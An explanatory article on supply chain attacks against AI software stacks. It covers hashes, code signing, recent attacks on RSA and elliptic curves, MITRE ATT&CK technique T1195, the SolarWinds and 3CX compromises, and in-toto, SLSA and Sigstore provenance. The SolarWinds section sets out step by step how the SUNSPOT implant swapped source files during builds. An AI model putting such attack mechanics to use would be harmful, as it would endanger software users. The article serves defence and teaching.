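# Supply chain compromise in AI software: hashes, signed provenance and MITRE technique T1195

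## Hashes, signatures and the parts of an AI software stack

In a supply chain compromise, an attacker alters a program, data file or device while its maker or a distributor still has it, and the victim then installs the altered version as usual. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, lists this as technique T1195 in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attacker behaviour. The entry has three sub-techniques: compromise of software dependencies and development tools (T1195.001), of finished software (T1195.002) and of hardware (T1195.003).

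The method attracts attackers because a single alteration can reach thousands of victims who trust the supplier. Attackers also have many components to choose from. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) cites a measurement by the company Synopsys that open-source components make up about 80% of the code in a typical codebase. An AI system has these components too, along with model weights, datasets and other files that ordinary software does not have.

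The main technical defences are cryptographic hashes, which let a user detect that a file has changed, and digital signatures, which let a user check who vouched for it. Both help establish provenance, a record of where an artifact came from and how its makers produced it. An artifact here is any file or bundle that one party delivers and another uses.

### What goes into an AI system

An AI stack is the set of components a model needs to run and do useful work. The operator of the finished system has usually written only a small part of it.

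| Part | What it is | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | Libraries of ready-made code | Volunteers and companies, who publish through registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript) |
| Build tools | Programs that compile, test and publish software | Open-source projects, and hosting companies such as GitHub |
| Containers | A program bundled with the system files it needs | Software and chip companies, or the operator's own engineers working on top of someone else's base image |
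| Weights | The numbers that a model learned in training | AI companies and university groups; many individuals publish modified versions |
| Tokenizer and templates | Files that cut text into units and lay out a conversation in the model's training format | The model's developer, though people who convert a model to another format may rewrite them |
| Datasets | Examples for training and testing | Research groups, companies and volunteers, often from web pages that other people wrote |
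| Agent instruction files | Plain-text directions that an AI agent reads before it starts work | The programmers on a project, or strangers who share such files online |
| Chips | Processors and memory | Design companies such as Nvidia, and the factories that manufacture for them |

Few of these parts go directly from maker to user. Weights and datasets mostly pass through a hub such as Hugging Face, a website that stores and distributes them. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents a system that checks models and datasets as they load onto a graphics processor. The paper assumes an attacker can attack them on the way to or from the hub, at the hub, or on the user's disk.

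### What a hash can establish

A cryptographic hash function converts a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a member of the SHA-2 family, produces 256 bits, which programs display as 64 characters, whether the file is a one-line script or a hundred gigabytes of weights. Changing one bit anywhere in the file produces an unrelated digest. For example, the letters "a" and "c" differ by a single bit in the standard computer encoding, but the SHA-256 digest of "a" begins ca978112 and that of "c" begins 2e7d2c03.

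This sensitivity comes from how the function processes a file. As Gan and Ghodsi explain, a function of this design first pads the file to a whole number of blocks (64 bytes each in SHA-256). It then feeds the blocks one after another into a compression function, which mixes each block with the output of the previous step. A difference in an early block therefore carries through every later step.

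There are far more possible files than digests, so some different files must share a digest. The function's security depends on how hard it is to find them, which varies with whether the attacker needs any two matching files or a match for one given file. An attacker who needs any two matching files (a collision) can hash many files and look for a match between any pair. Among n files there are about n²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1 in 2^256, so a match becomes likely once n is around 2^128. An attacker who has to match one given file has a 1 in 2^256 chance with each attempt, so the search takes about 2^256 attempts. Brute force is impractical even for finding a collision, since a machine that computed 10^21 digests a second would need about eleven billion years to compute 2^128 of them.

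The attacker's task depends on who wrote the original file. An outsider who wants to replace an honest publisher's package with a poisoned copy has to match the digest of that package. A contributor who supplies the original needs only a collision, which is a pair of different files with the same digest. The contributor prepares a harmless file and a harmful one that collide, submits the harmless one for approval, and ships the other. Researchers have produced collisions for the older hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, which is reason enough not to sign with them, although nobody has shown a practical way to match the digest of a file that someone else chose.

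A digest can reveal tampering only if the user compares it with a reference value they have good reason to trust. Suppose a small laboratory offers a model for download and prints its SHA-256 digest under the link. An attacker who steals the password to the web server can upload an altered model and replace the printed digest with that of the altered file. A user who then downloads the model and computes its digest will find that it matches the one on the page, but the match shows only that the file was not damaged during download. A user who had recorded the original digest before the attack, or got it from a colleague, would detect the substitution.

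### From a file to a key, and from a key to a name

A digital signature deals with part of this problem. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. To sign a file, the signer computes its digest and uses the private key to produce a value that depends on both. Anyone with the public key can then check that value against the digest of their own copy of the file, and a match ties that copy to the signer's key.

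In RSA, one of the oldest schemes, the signer picks two large secret primes and publishes their product N along with an exponent e. The signer uses the primes to compute a private exponent d. The signer then adds extra bytes, called padding, around the digest to get a number m, and computes the signature s = m^d mod N. A verifier computes s^e mod N to recover m and compares it with the padded digest of the file. For decades the best known way to forge s was to factor N.

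An attacker on the laboratory's web server can replace both the file and its digest, but cannot produce a valid signature for the new file without the private key, which the laboratory keeps elsewhere. This protection fails if users fetch the public key from the same server, because the attacker can replace that too. Users therefore still need a trustworthy reference value, but with signing they need only one key, which they can obtain once and rely on for years, instead of a new digest for every release.

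A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a given public key belongs to a given party. Someone must also vouch for the authority's own key, so certificates form a chain. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) describes the chain that web browsers use, in which a root authority signs an intermediate authority's certificate, the intermediate authority signs the website's certificate, and the root certificate ships with the browser. Software signing on the major operating systems works in much the same way. Microsoft announced its system, Authenticode, in June 1996. Debian, a version of Linux, instead signs the index of its package repository with keys that its users already have.

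A verifier also has to check that the signing key belongs to the expected laboratory. Anyone, including an attacker, can get a key and sign a file with it, so a valid signature alone doesn't show that the file came from that laboratory.

Kalu and Davis argue that signing is useful even when a well-run registry authenticates its publishers and serves files over encrypted connections, because files are often copied outside the registry. They accept that a signature can be redundant at the moment of download from a hardened registry. But companies keep copies in internal caches, volunteers run public mirrors, and the operators of isolated networks carry files in on removable media. The registry's access controls and audit logs don't cover these copies, whereas a signature stays with the file. Registries also fail. Intruders broke into RubyGems.org, the registry for the Ruby language, in 2013,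 and in 2016 a server bug made it possible to replace certain packages there. The reasoning is sound, but Kalu and Davis do not count how often attackers have come in through a mirror or a cache.

### Four claims about a file

People who call a package "verified" may have any of four claims in mind, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- The file is unchanged since someone computed a reference digest. A hash supports this, if the reference value is trustworthy.
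- The file came from a particular party. This takes a signature, plus a certificate or some other reliable way to learn whose key it is.
- A particular process made the file, for instance an automated build from public source code. The evidence here is an attestation, a signed statement about the file from the system that built it.
- The file behaves safely. No hash, signature, certificate or attestation can support this. The evidence has to come from reading the code, scanning it, testing it or confining it while it runs, and such evidence is never complete.

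A signed file can be malicious even if it is unchanged, comes from the company that signed it and went through that company's usual process. An insider could cause this by tampering with the file before the company signs it. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. If a signature makes a user more confident that a file is safe, that confidence comes from the user's opinion of the signer.

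### RSA-1024 and the trouble with old signatures

Signatures depend on certain mathematical problems staying hard. In September 2026, researchers at the University of California San Diego and Inria, a French research institute, demonstrated a way to forge RSA signatures without finding the secret primes. In bare RSA, which has no padding, the signature on a × b is the signature on a times the signature on b. An attacker who gets a signing service to process enough chosen numbers can later combine the results into a signature on a number the service never saw. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that the attack takes about 2^65 operations for a 1024-bit key, against 2^80 for factoring, and about 2^90 for a 2048-bit key, against 2^112. Most everyday uses of RSA do not expose the bare operation, but some signing hardware does.

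In November Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published another run of the same attack, carried out with cryptographers from the same two institutions. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that two AI agents wrote some 33,500 lines of code and repeated the 1024-bit forgery in under four days. The work took 391 core-years (one core-year is a single processor core running for a year), compared with 1,380 for the September team. Most of the saving came from better code and organisation. The agents worked against a software imitation of a signing device, with a test problem known in advance. An attacker would still have to send about four billion queries to the real device.

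DeepMind also found that padding gives less protection than people had assumed. With a common padding format (PKCS#1 v1.5), the padding in a 1024-bit RSA block stops making the attack harder once the attacker controls at least 65 of the block's 128 bytes. Software signing usually falls below that threshold, because a SHA-256 digest fills only 32 bytes. For such short digests, DeepMind estimates that its method improves on the earlier algorithm about 1,600-fold, but nobody has run it at realistic sizes. The attack does not apply to a device that computes the digest itself.

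A separate DeepMind paper covers factoring many keys of the same size. An initial preparation would take about as much work as breaking one key, and each further 1024-bit key would then take roughly one-thirtieth of that work. This figure is calculated, and no one has implemented the method yet.

The risk to old signatures depends on whether the key is still in use. If a signing device with a 1024-bit key still answers requests, a well-funded attacker who can reach it can now forge signatures. If the owner has retired the device, the attacker cannot query it and must factor the key instead, which Antipov says would take 500,000 to a million core-years, or about 20 to 40 months on 300,000 cores. That is expensive, but a state might be able to do it. The US standards body NIST has long ruled out new signatures with 1024-bit keys but still allows verifiers to accept old ones. Accepting them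 is risky because a verifier cannot tell from the signature alone whether it was made in 2008 or last week. An archive that relies on such signatures needs independent evidence of their date, or digests recorded at the time. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, as Kovacs (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Rumours in late November that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048 were not borne out.

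### Elliptic curves in late 2026

Many newer signatures use elliptic curves instead of RSA. The private key is a number k, and the public key is the result of adding a fixed point on the curve to itself k times. Recovering k from the public key is the discrete logarithm problem. One of the most common curves is P-256, which is unrelated to SHA-256 despite the similar name.

In late October a group in Bochum posted an algorithm that solves this problem on an ordinary computer in expected time 2^(O(b/(log b)^(1/4))), where b is the size of the curve's underlying prime in bits. Earlier general methods took exponential time, about 2^128 operations for P-256, according to Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*. The new algorithm is faster for very large b, but the formula gives little indication of its speed on P-256. At b = 256 the divisor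 (log b)^(1/4) is only about 1.7, so the running time depends on the constant hidden in the O. The preprint gives no concrete cost for P-256, and nobody has publicly recovered a key.

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant algorithms. It cited discoveries by AI companies but did not identify the algorithms at risk. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda infers that 256-bit curves, including P-256 and the Ed25519 signature scheme, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought, and that RSA and the larger curve P-384 may serve as stopgaps. Google then announced, in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, that from 15 March 2027 its browser will show a full-page warning for any website whose certificate depends on an authority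 with a P-256 key. Such authorities signed 27.5% of the certificates issued in November, according to a count cited in Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026).

Three and a half months is very short notice for a change on that scale, which strongly suggests that Google takes the weakness seriously. The short notice does not show that anyone can break P-256 today. A joint government statement said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Nadim Kobeissi, who runs a cryptography consultancy, thinks the discoveries have "partially weakened" a family of curves, but he says in *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) that nothing in the browser makers' moves points to a practical break.

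Chrome's rule covers only websites, but ECDSA, the signature scheme that uses P-256, is also common in software signing. Gan and Ghodsi use it as their example of how Sigstore, a widely used set of signing services, signs a digest. If P-256 is broken, an attacker could work out a publisher's private key from the public one and sign anything in the publisher's name. A digest the user had recorded beforehand would still expose a swapped file. The algorithms Valsorda suspects are all public-key algorithms, and SHA-256 is a hash function.

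### Signatures built from hashes

Nearly every signature scheme, including RSA and ECDSA, signs a digest of the file. The term "hash-based signature" refers only to schemes that also use a hash function in place of number theory. The simplest version signs a single bit. The signer picks two random secrets, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the digest of each. To sign a 0, the signer reveals the secret for 0, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published digest. Signing a 256-bit digest this way takes 512 secrets, of which the signer reveals 256, or about eight kilobytes. A forger would have to find an input that produces a published digest, which a good hash function makes infeasible. Each key is good for only one signature, because a second would reveal more of the secrets and let a forger combine them into new signatures.

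LMS and XMSS, two NIST-approved signature schemes, group many one-time keys under a single public key, and the signer must reliably record which ones have been used. SLH-DSA, also a NIST standard, does not need this record but has larger signatures. The security of all three depends only on the hash function, and known quantum algorithms weaken hash functions far less than they weaken RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography.

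Their size is why most plans for quantum-resistant signatures favour ML-DSA, whose security comes from problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Confidence in lattices has slipped a little. In 2026 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, working with its Mythos Preview model, found an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a lattice-based candidate in a NIST contest. On 30 November Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-DSA. The algorithm is slower than existing methods at the key sizes in use, and Anthropic still counts ML-DSA among the strongest algorithms available, but it has less long-term confidence in the kind of lattice ML-DSA uses. More than twenty cryptographers who reviewed the work, quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, advised users to continue the transition, combine schemes with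 different mathematical foundations, and design systems so that engineers can quickly swap one scheme for another.

Replacing a signature scheme is fairly easy for a software package but much harder for a chip, where the key that checks the first software to run may be fixed in the circuits. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA wants buyers to prioritize quantum-resistant signatures on firmware (the software built into a device) and the hardware that verifies them, because owners may be unable to update either after purchase.

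## Signed malware and the writing of technique T1195, 2017 to 2020

In 2017 attackers twice reached large numbers of victims through the normal downloads and updates of legitimate software. In June the group known as Sandworm replaced an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, with a malicious one that spread NotPetya, which destroyed data on the computers it infected. In September security researchers reported a backdoor (code that gives an outsider hidden access) in version 5.33 of CCleaner, a clean-up utility for Windows. According to MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020), the ATT&CK entry on tampering with finished software, this was a legitimate, signed release that users downloaded from CCleaner's own distribution site, so the signature gave them no warning.

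MITRE created T1195 the following April. The technique's references include a report on the CCleaner attack that the antivirus company Avast had published a month earlier.

### How ATT&CK is organised

ATT&CK describes attacks at several levels of detail. A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of it. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the tactic the "why" and the technique the "how". A procedure is what one attacker did, such as Sandworm's replacement of the M.E.Doc update. Most entries list procedure examples, with references to public reports, and mitigations, measures that can stop the technique from working.

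The catalogue grew out of exercises that MITRE ran on part of its own network, in which one team imitated known intruders and another tried to detect them. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) reports that the first public version, in 2015, listed 96 techniques. The version of October 2026 has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks and cloud services alone, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

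MITRE bases ATT&CK mostly on publicly reported incidents, and partly on research into new attack methods. This keeps the catalogue close to what attackers do rather than what is possible only in theory. But MITRE usually adds an attack only after it has succeeded somewhere and someone has published an account of it. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. They also warn readers not to treat ATT&CK as a checklist, since no organisation can cover every technique, let alone every procedure.

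ATT&CK at first covered only what intruders did after entering a network, while a separate model, PRE-ATT&CK, covered the earlier stages. In April 2018, MITRE added part of the PRE-ATT&CK material to ATT&CK under a new tactic, Initial Access (MITRE, *Updates*, 2018). T1195 belongs to this tactic, so it describes a supply chain attack as a way into the customer's network. Other techniques cover the attacker's earlier break-in at the supplier.

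### The scope of T1195

MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2018), the main T1195 entry, lists nine forms of tampering. Four occur during development, when an attacker can alter the developers' tools, working environment, source code repositories or open-source dependencies. Later, an attacker can tamper with the update mechanism, replace a finished program with a modified version, infect storage media at the factory, sell counterfeits to legitimate distributors or intercept a shipment.

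Some attackers choose their victims in advance, while others send malicious software to everyone who uses a product and then follow up with only a few of them. MITRE cites the CCleaner attack as an example of the second approach.

In March 2020 MITRE divided T1195 into three sub-techniques, as part of a wider effort to break up entries that had become too broad. The AI examples in this table are hypothetical.

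| Sub-technique | What the attacker alters | Example in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| T1195.001, dependencies and development tools | Code libraries, and the tools developers use to write, test and build software | An attacker adds password-stealing code to a Python library that a laboratory's training script imports |
| T1195.002, finished software | An application's source code, its updates or its compiled releases | An attacker tampers with the installer of a desktop program that runs language models |
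| T1195.003, hardware | Devices, their components or their firmware | An attacker changes the firmware of a graphics-processor server before it reaches the data centre |

T1195.001 and T1195.002 differ mainly in who receives the altered item. T1195.001 covers libraries and build tools, which go to developers, and T1195.002 covers applications, which go to the people who run them. The distinction is less clear when an attacker poisons a library and a company unknowingly ships it inside a product, because the company has received a bad dependency and its customers a bad application. MITRE's text does not settle which label such a case should get.

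There is much less evidence for T1195.003. MITRE warns that a hardware backdoor can be hard to detect and give an attacker a high degree of control, but lists no real attack under the sub-technique. The main T1195 entry does cite two cases of removable media infected at the factory, involving IBM and Schneider Electric.

Model weights and datasets do not appear in T1195 or any of its sub-techniques. MITRE covers them in ATLAS, its separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

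### SolarWinds, from the break-in to the signed update

The SolarWinds attack, which did most to change opinion about signing, was already under way when MITRE published the sub-techniques. SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, which organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders got into the company and altered Orion while SolarWinds was building it.

How the intruders got in remains uncertain. In *Questions for the Record*, its written answers to the US Senate, SolarWinds reported three likely routes but did not settle on one. The company's *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* traced the first suspicious activity to September 2019, but investigators later found evidence that the intruders had been there since the beginning of that year, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

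In October 2019 the intruders added empty classes, which are code containers with nothing in them, to test whether they could get a change into an Orion release, according to Microsoft. The classes went out in the release, and SolarWinds did not notice.

For the real attack they wrote a program that investigators named SUNSPOT and installed it on a build server, a machine that turns source code into finished software. The copy that investigators recovered dates from 20 February 2020. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by a security company that SolarWinds had hired, explains how it worked:

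1. SUNSPOT started whenever the server did. Once a second it looked for MsBuild.exe, the Microsoft program that runs the build.
2. When it found one, it read that program's command line from memory to see whether the server was building Orion.
3. If so, it computed the MD5 digest of a source file called InventoryManager.cs and compared it with a stored value. It ran the same check on its own malicious replacement for that file.
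4. If both digests matched, it saved a copy of the original file and put the replacement in its place before the compiler read it.
5. When the build had finished, it restored the original and deleted the spare copy.

The digest check helped the attackers avoid detection. If SolarWinds' developers had changed the file, the replacement might no longer have worked with the rest of the code, and a failed build would have led someone to look for the cause. MD5 was good enough, despite its known collisions, because nobody was trying to trick SUNSPOT with a colliding file. The attackers also turned off compiler warnings around their added code and built in a way to stop SUNSPOT quietly without interrupting a file replacement.

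The build produced a library containing a backdoor that investigators called SUNBURST. SolarWinds signed the library as it signed any other release. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the security company's first public account of the attack, dates the signature on one such file to 24 March 2020, thirteen days after MITRE created T1195.002. SolarWinds posted the update on its website, and customers' administrators installed it.

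SolarWinds signed the malicious update itself, so the signature was genuine and the attackers did not need to steal the signing key. SANS's *What you need to know about the SolarWinds supply chain attack* says SANS staff did not believe that anyone had compromised the certificate. A customer who checked the update would have found SolarWinds's name on it and no sign of alteration since signing. If SolarWinds had published the file's SHA-256 digest on its website, that would have matched too.

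Once installed, SUNBURST waited about two weeks, then checked the machine for security tools and contacted the attackers' servers with traffic that imitated Orion's own. The attackers removed their code from SolarWinds' build environment in June 2020, and the company learned of the attack only on 12 December. Sudhakar Ramakrishna, who became chief executive the following month, estimated that 18,000 customers may have downloaded the code but said that far fewer were affected, according to WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*. US officials attributed the operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

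### What a signature at the end of a build covers

A signature applied at the end of a build covers whatever the build produced. No one had compared the SolarWinds library with its developers' source code before the company signed it, so the signature was not evidence that the two matched.

SUNSPOT altered the source file on the build server only while the build was running, then restored the original, so better code review would not have caught the change. Requiring programmers to sign every source code change would not have helped either, unless the build server had also checked those signatures during compilation, and the intruders controlled that server.

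SolarWinds drew a similar lesson. Ramakrishna (2021), in *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna*, told a Senate committee that code-signing practices "have proven to be inadequate". The company planned to build its software in several independent pipelines and compare the results, which requires reproducible builds. If two servers compile the same source code in exactly the same way, the output files have the same digest. Tampering with the output of only one server would produce a mismatch, so an attacker would have to make the same change on every server to avoid detection.

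Many compilers write the time or a folder name into their output, so engineers have to remove such differences before the digests can match. Comparing the digests also does not detect a malicious change in the source code, because every server would build the same backdoor.

Ramakrishna also told the senators that the attackers' methods could work against any software company. He had an obvious interest in saying so. But his criticism of code signing does not depend on his word, because FireEye, Microsoft and SANS all say the malicious file carried SolarWinds' signature.

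The signature helped investigators work out where the attack had happened. If the file had been unsigned or signed by someone else, that would have suggested that someone had swapped the download on its way to the customer. Microsoft correctly inferred from the signature that the attackers had probably reached SolarWinds' development or distribution pipeline. SolarWinds later re-signed its products with new certificates because it had used the old one to sign both clean and backdoored releases.

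### 3CX and second-order compromise

Attackers can compromise a software supplier through software the supplier itself uses. This happened in 2023 to 3CX, which makes telephone software for businesses. The attackers, whom investigators suspected of working for North Korea, first tampered with a trading application that its maker no longer supported. After someone at 3CX downloaded and ran it, the attackers got into the company's systems and modified the environments in which 3CX built its Windows and macOS software. MITRE files both compromises under T1195.002.

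MITRE calls this a "second-order" supply chain compromise, in which the attacker uses access gained from one compromise to tamper with another product and reach more victims. The original entry did not include the idea. The ATT&CK version 16.1 text reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1195 Supply Chain Compromise* also omits it, but the center's copy from version 19.1 includes it and cites a report on 3CX.

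Checking the direct supplier is not enough for anyone who relies on signatures. A 3CX customer might have known 3CX's signing certificate and examined its security practices, but would have had no reason to look into a discontinued trading program. AI companies have the same problem. A team that downloads a container from a reputable chip company also depends on whatever that company's engineers have installed on their build machines.

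### The mitigations MITRE lists

In August 2026 MITRE listed six mitigations for T1195. It advised developers to choose third-party libraries carefully and lock them to specific versions, and organisations to take packages from internal repositories that hold only approved ones. It also recommended scanning for vulnerabilities, removing unused or unmaintained software, running programs with as few permissions as possible and checking system integrity at startup.

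Most of these measures would have done little against the SolarWinds attack. Version locking would have protected customers who stayed on a release from before March 2020, though they would have missed later fixes. It would also have kept the backdoor in place for anyone who locked one of the three compromised versions. An internal repository depends on its approval process, and an administrator who approved updates because they had a valid signature would have approved this one. Vulnerability scanners look mainly for known flaws, and SUNBURST was new. Start-up checks help against altered firmware, which is why MITRE lists them as the only mitigation for T1195.003, but they do not inspect ordinary applications for backdoors.

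Limiting permissions could at least have reduced the damage. The advice on unmaintained software fits the 3CX case, because the attackers got in through an unmaintained program.

Blocking Orion's internet access might have stopped SUNBURST, even for customers who had installed the malicious update. Ramakrishna testified that the backdoor worked only if Orion had access to the internet, which Orion did not need to run. The six mitigations do not include restricting what a program can connect to, although this precaution does not depend on anyone recognising the malicious file.

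Code signing is also missing from the list, although MITRE's *Code Signing* (2019), the catalogue's page on that mitigation, calls it a "critical defense against supply chain" attacks. In July 2026 the page listed about twenty techniques and sub-techniques that signing helps to counter, but not T1195. The entry for T1195.002, where signing would seem most relevant, has only two mitigations, software updates and vulnerability scanning. Judged by its title, the first fits the SolarWinds attack poorly, because customers got the backdoor by updating, but MITRE's text is mostly about removing software that nobody uses or maintains.

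MITRE issued version 20 of the catalogue in October 2026 and revised T1195.001 in November, mainly to add instruction files for AI agents. The revised entry, MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise*, still does not list code signing as a mitigation. The closest mitigation concerns GitHub Actions, ready-made steps that developers add to a build pipeline. MITRE suggests that developers refer to an action by its commit hash, which identifies one exact version, because the action's owner or an intruder can point a version label at different code.

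One could defend the omission for the attacks through CCleaner and SolarWinds, since ATT&CK defines a mitigation as something that can prevent a technique from succeeding, and signatures did not prevent those attacks. But T1195.002 also covers attacks that replaced a genuine download with a doctored copy. One group put backdoored installers on an Italian website for the file-compression program WinRAR, and another distributed a doctored version of PuTTY, a tool for connecting to remote computers. A user who knows whose signature to expect has a good chance of catching such a swap, and MITRE treats a signature or hash mismatch as a warning sign in its detection advice.

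Other versions of the catalogue include signing. MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020), the equivalent entry for industrial control systems, recommends digital signatures and hashes for critical software and firmware, along with a bill of materials (a list of a product's components). In the European Space Agency's adaptation of ATT&CK for spacecraft, *Digital signing of software components* (2023) lists signing as a mitigation for T1195, although its description was still marked "TBD". MITRE has given no reason for the difference. The main entry would be more accurate if it included code signing, with a note that it only protects against tampering after the software is signed.

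### Using T1195 in practice

T1195 is most useful as a common vocabulary. When Google's threat analysts write that most of the far-reaching supply chain attacks they tracked in 2025 and early 2026 fell under T1195.001, readers at other companies know which kind of attack they mean. Readers can also see a change from 2017 to 2020, when the best-known cases belonged under T1195.002. A security team can use the procedure examples to plan exercises or to ask which of the recorded attacks its defences would have caught.

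Analysts do not always apply the labels in the same way. FireEye, which described what happened to SolarWinds' customers, classified the attack as T1195.002 and also as T1553.002, the technique of signing malicious code so that it looks legitimate. CrowdStrike, which described what happened inside SolarWinds, assigned nine techniques to SUNSPOT but did not include T1195. It recorded the swapped source file as manipulation of stored data. MITRE nevertheless lists SUNSPOT as an example of T1195.002. Each choice is reasonable given what the analyst was describing, but anyone who counts supply chain attacks by searching reports for "T1195" will miss some.

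The label is also too broad to guide the choice of a check. T1195.002 covers both a backdoor inserted during the build and an installer that an attacker swaps on a download site. A signature check can catch the swapped installer, but catching the backdoor takes evidence of which source code went into the build, which machine compiled it and whether another machine gets the same result. T1195's mitigations do not include obtaining this evidence from suppliers.

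## Signed build records: in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore, 2019 to 2024

By recording what it did and signing the record, a build system can supply the evidence that was missing in the SolarWinds case. Researchers at New York University published in-toto, a framework for such records, in 2019, more than a year before SolarWinds learned of the attack. In 2021 Google proposed SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification that grades how hard a build's provenance is to forge. That year Google, Red Hat and Purdue University also started Sigstore, which lets developers sign software without managing long-lived keys. Package registries then built on this work, with npm introducing signed provenance in 2023 and PyPI following in 2024, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026).

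### An in-toto statement inside its envelope

In this invented example, a small team publishes ferntext, a Python package that cleans text for training language models. The team's build pipeline on GitHub produces version 1.4.0 as a wheel, the usual format for ready-to-install Python packages, and generates an in-toto statement describing it. The field names below come from in-toto's *Statement layer specification*.

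| Field | Value for ferntext | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `_type` | in-toto Statement, version 1 | Identifies the format |
| `subject`: `name` | ferntext-1.4.0-py3-none-any.whl | Names the file |
| `subject`: `digest` | SHA-256, 5d07…e19a | Ties the statement to the file's exact contents |
| `predicateType` | SLSA provenance, version 1 | Identifies the kind of claim that follows |
| `predicate` | Builder: GitHub's hosted machines. Source: repository fern-lab/ferntext, commit 8c1f…. Instructions: release.yml. Dependencies: a digest for each | Makes the claim |

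The predicate can hold any kind of claim, such as the result of a vulnerability scan. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) summarises the SLSA provenance predicate as covering the builder's identity, the build instructions, parameters and environment variables, and the digests of dependencies. Most attestations on PyPI contain a simpler claim. By default, the standard publishing tool attests only that an authorised publisher released the file, and PyPI's *Security model and considerations* describes claims about the build itself as rarer.

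Under in-toto's rules, a statement applies to any file with the right digest, whatever the file's name. PyPI requires each statement to cover exactly one file and to match both its name and its SHA-256 digest, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Index hosted attestations*. Without the name check, someone who controls a mirror could take the genuine wheel for version 1.3.0, which has a known security hole, and serve it as 1.4.0 with its genuine attestation.

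The pipeline puts the statement into an envelope with three fields: the payload (the statement itself), the payload type and one or more signatures. The signature covers more than the payload. As the programming reference *package dsse* sets out, the signer builds a single string from a fixed label, the length of the type, the type, the length of the payload and the payload. If the ferntext statement is 742 bytes long, the signed string begins:

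```
DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 742
```

The 742 bytes of the statement follow after a space. The lengths show where each part ends. The pipeline signs the type along with the statement, so nobody can pass the signature off as approval of another kind of document containing the same bytes. The envelope carries the statement exactly as the pipeline wrote it, because rearranging the spacing would change the digest and break the signature.

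### The SLSA build levels

A signed record is only as reliable as the system that wrote it. SLSA therefore grades build systems, and SLSA's *Build* describes four levels.

| Level | Requirement | What it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing |
| L1 | The build platform automatically records who built the package, by what process and from what inputs. The record may be incomplete and unsigned | Mistakes, such as a release from a commit that is missing from the public repository. Forging the record is trivial |
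| L2 | A hosted platform runs the build, then generates and signs the record. Users check that the record is authentic | Anyone who alters the package after the build. It also deters people with a job to lose or a prosecution to fear |
| L3 | The platform also keeps builds from influencing one another, and keeps its signing secrets away from the project's own build steps | Tampering during the build by an insider, a thief with stolen credentials or another customer of the platform |

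The rule about signing secrets matters because a build runs code from the project and often from its dependencies. If that code could read the platform's signing key, an attacker could use a single compromised dependency to sign a false record.

Level 2 would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack. SUNSPOT swapped a source file on the build server during compilation, so a Level 2 server could have signed a record that listed the correct source code for a backdoored library. Level 3 would have made the attack harder, because SUNSPOT stayed on one server and waited for the next build, which isolation between builds should prevent. But an intruder who controls the build platform also controls what it signs. SLSA claims only that forging a Level 3 record is beyond most adversaries, and Russia's foreign intelligence service is more capable than most. Comparing the output of several independent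 builds, as SolarWinds planned to do, avoids relying on any one platform.

The build levels do not cover malicious source code. An earlier version of SLSA had a single scale from 1 to 4 that included requirements for source code. Version 1.0 dropped them to focus on builds, and version 1.2 brought them back as a separate track.

### Signing with a key that lasts for minutes

Sigstore replaces the signing key that a developer must guard for years with one that exists only for a single signing session. The ferntext pipeline signs its wheel in these steps, which Sigstore's *Threat Model* and PyPI describe in much the same way:

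1. The pipeline asks GitHub for an OIDC token, a short-lived credential that identifies the repository and the workflow file (the script that runs the build).
2. The signing program generates a key pair in memory. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token, enters a draft of the certificate in a public log and returns the finished certificate. This binds the public key to the identity in the token, here release.yml in fern-lab/ferntext, and expires after about ten minutes.
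4. The program signs the envelope, which contains the wheel's digest, with the private key.
5. It sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log of signing events. Rekor returns a signed timestamp, and the program can discard the private key.

By the time anyone installs ferntext, the certificate has expired, but the Rekor timestamp lets the user confirm that the pipeline signed the wheel while the certificate was valid. An attacker who breaks into the team's computers a month later will find no signing key.

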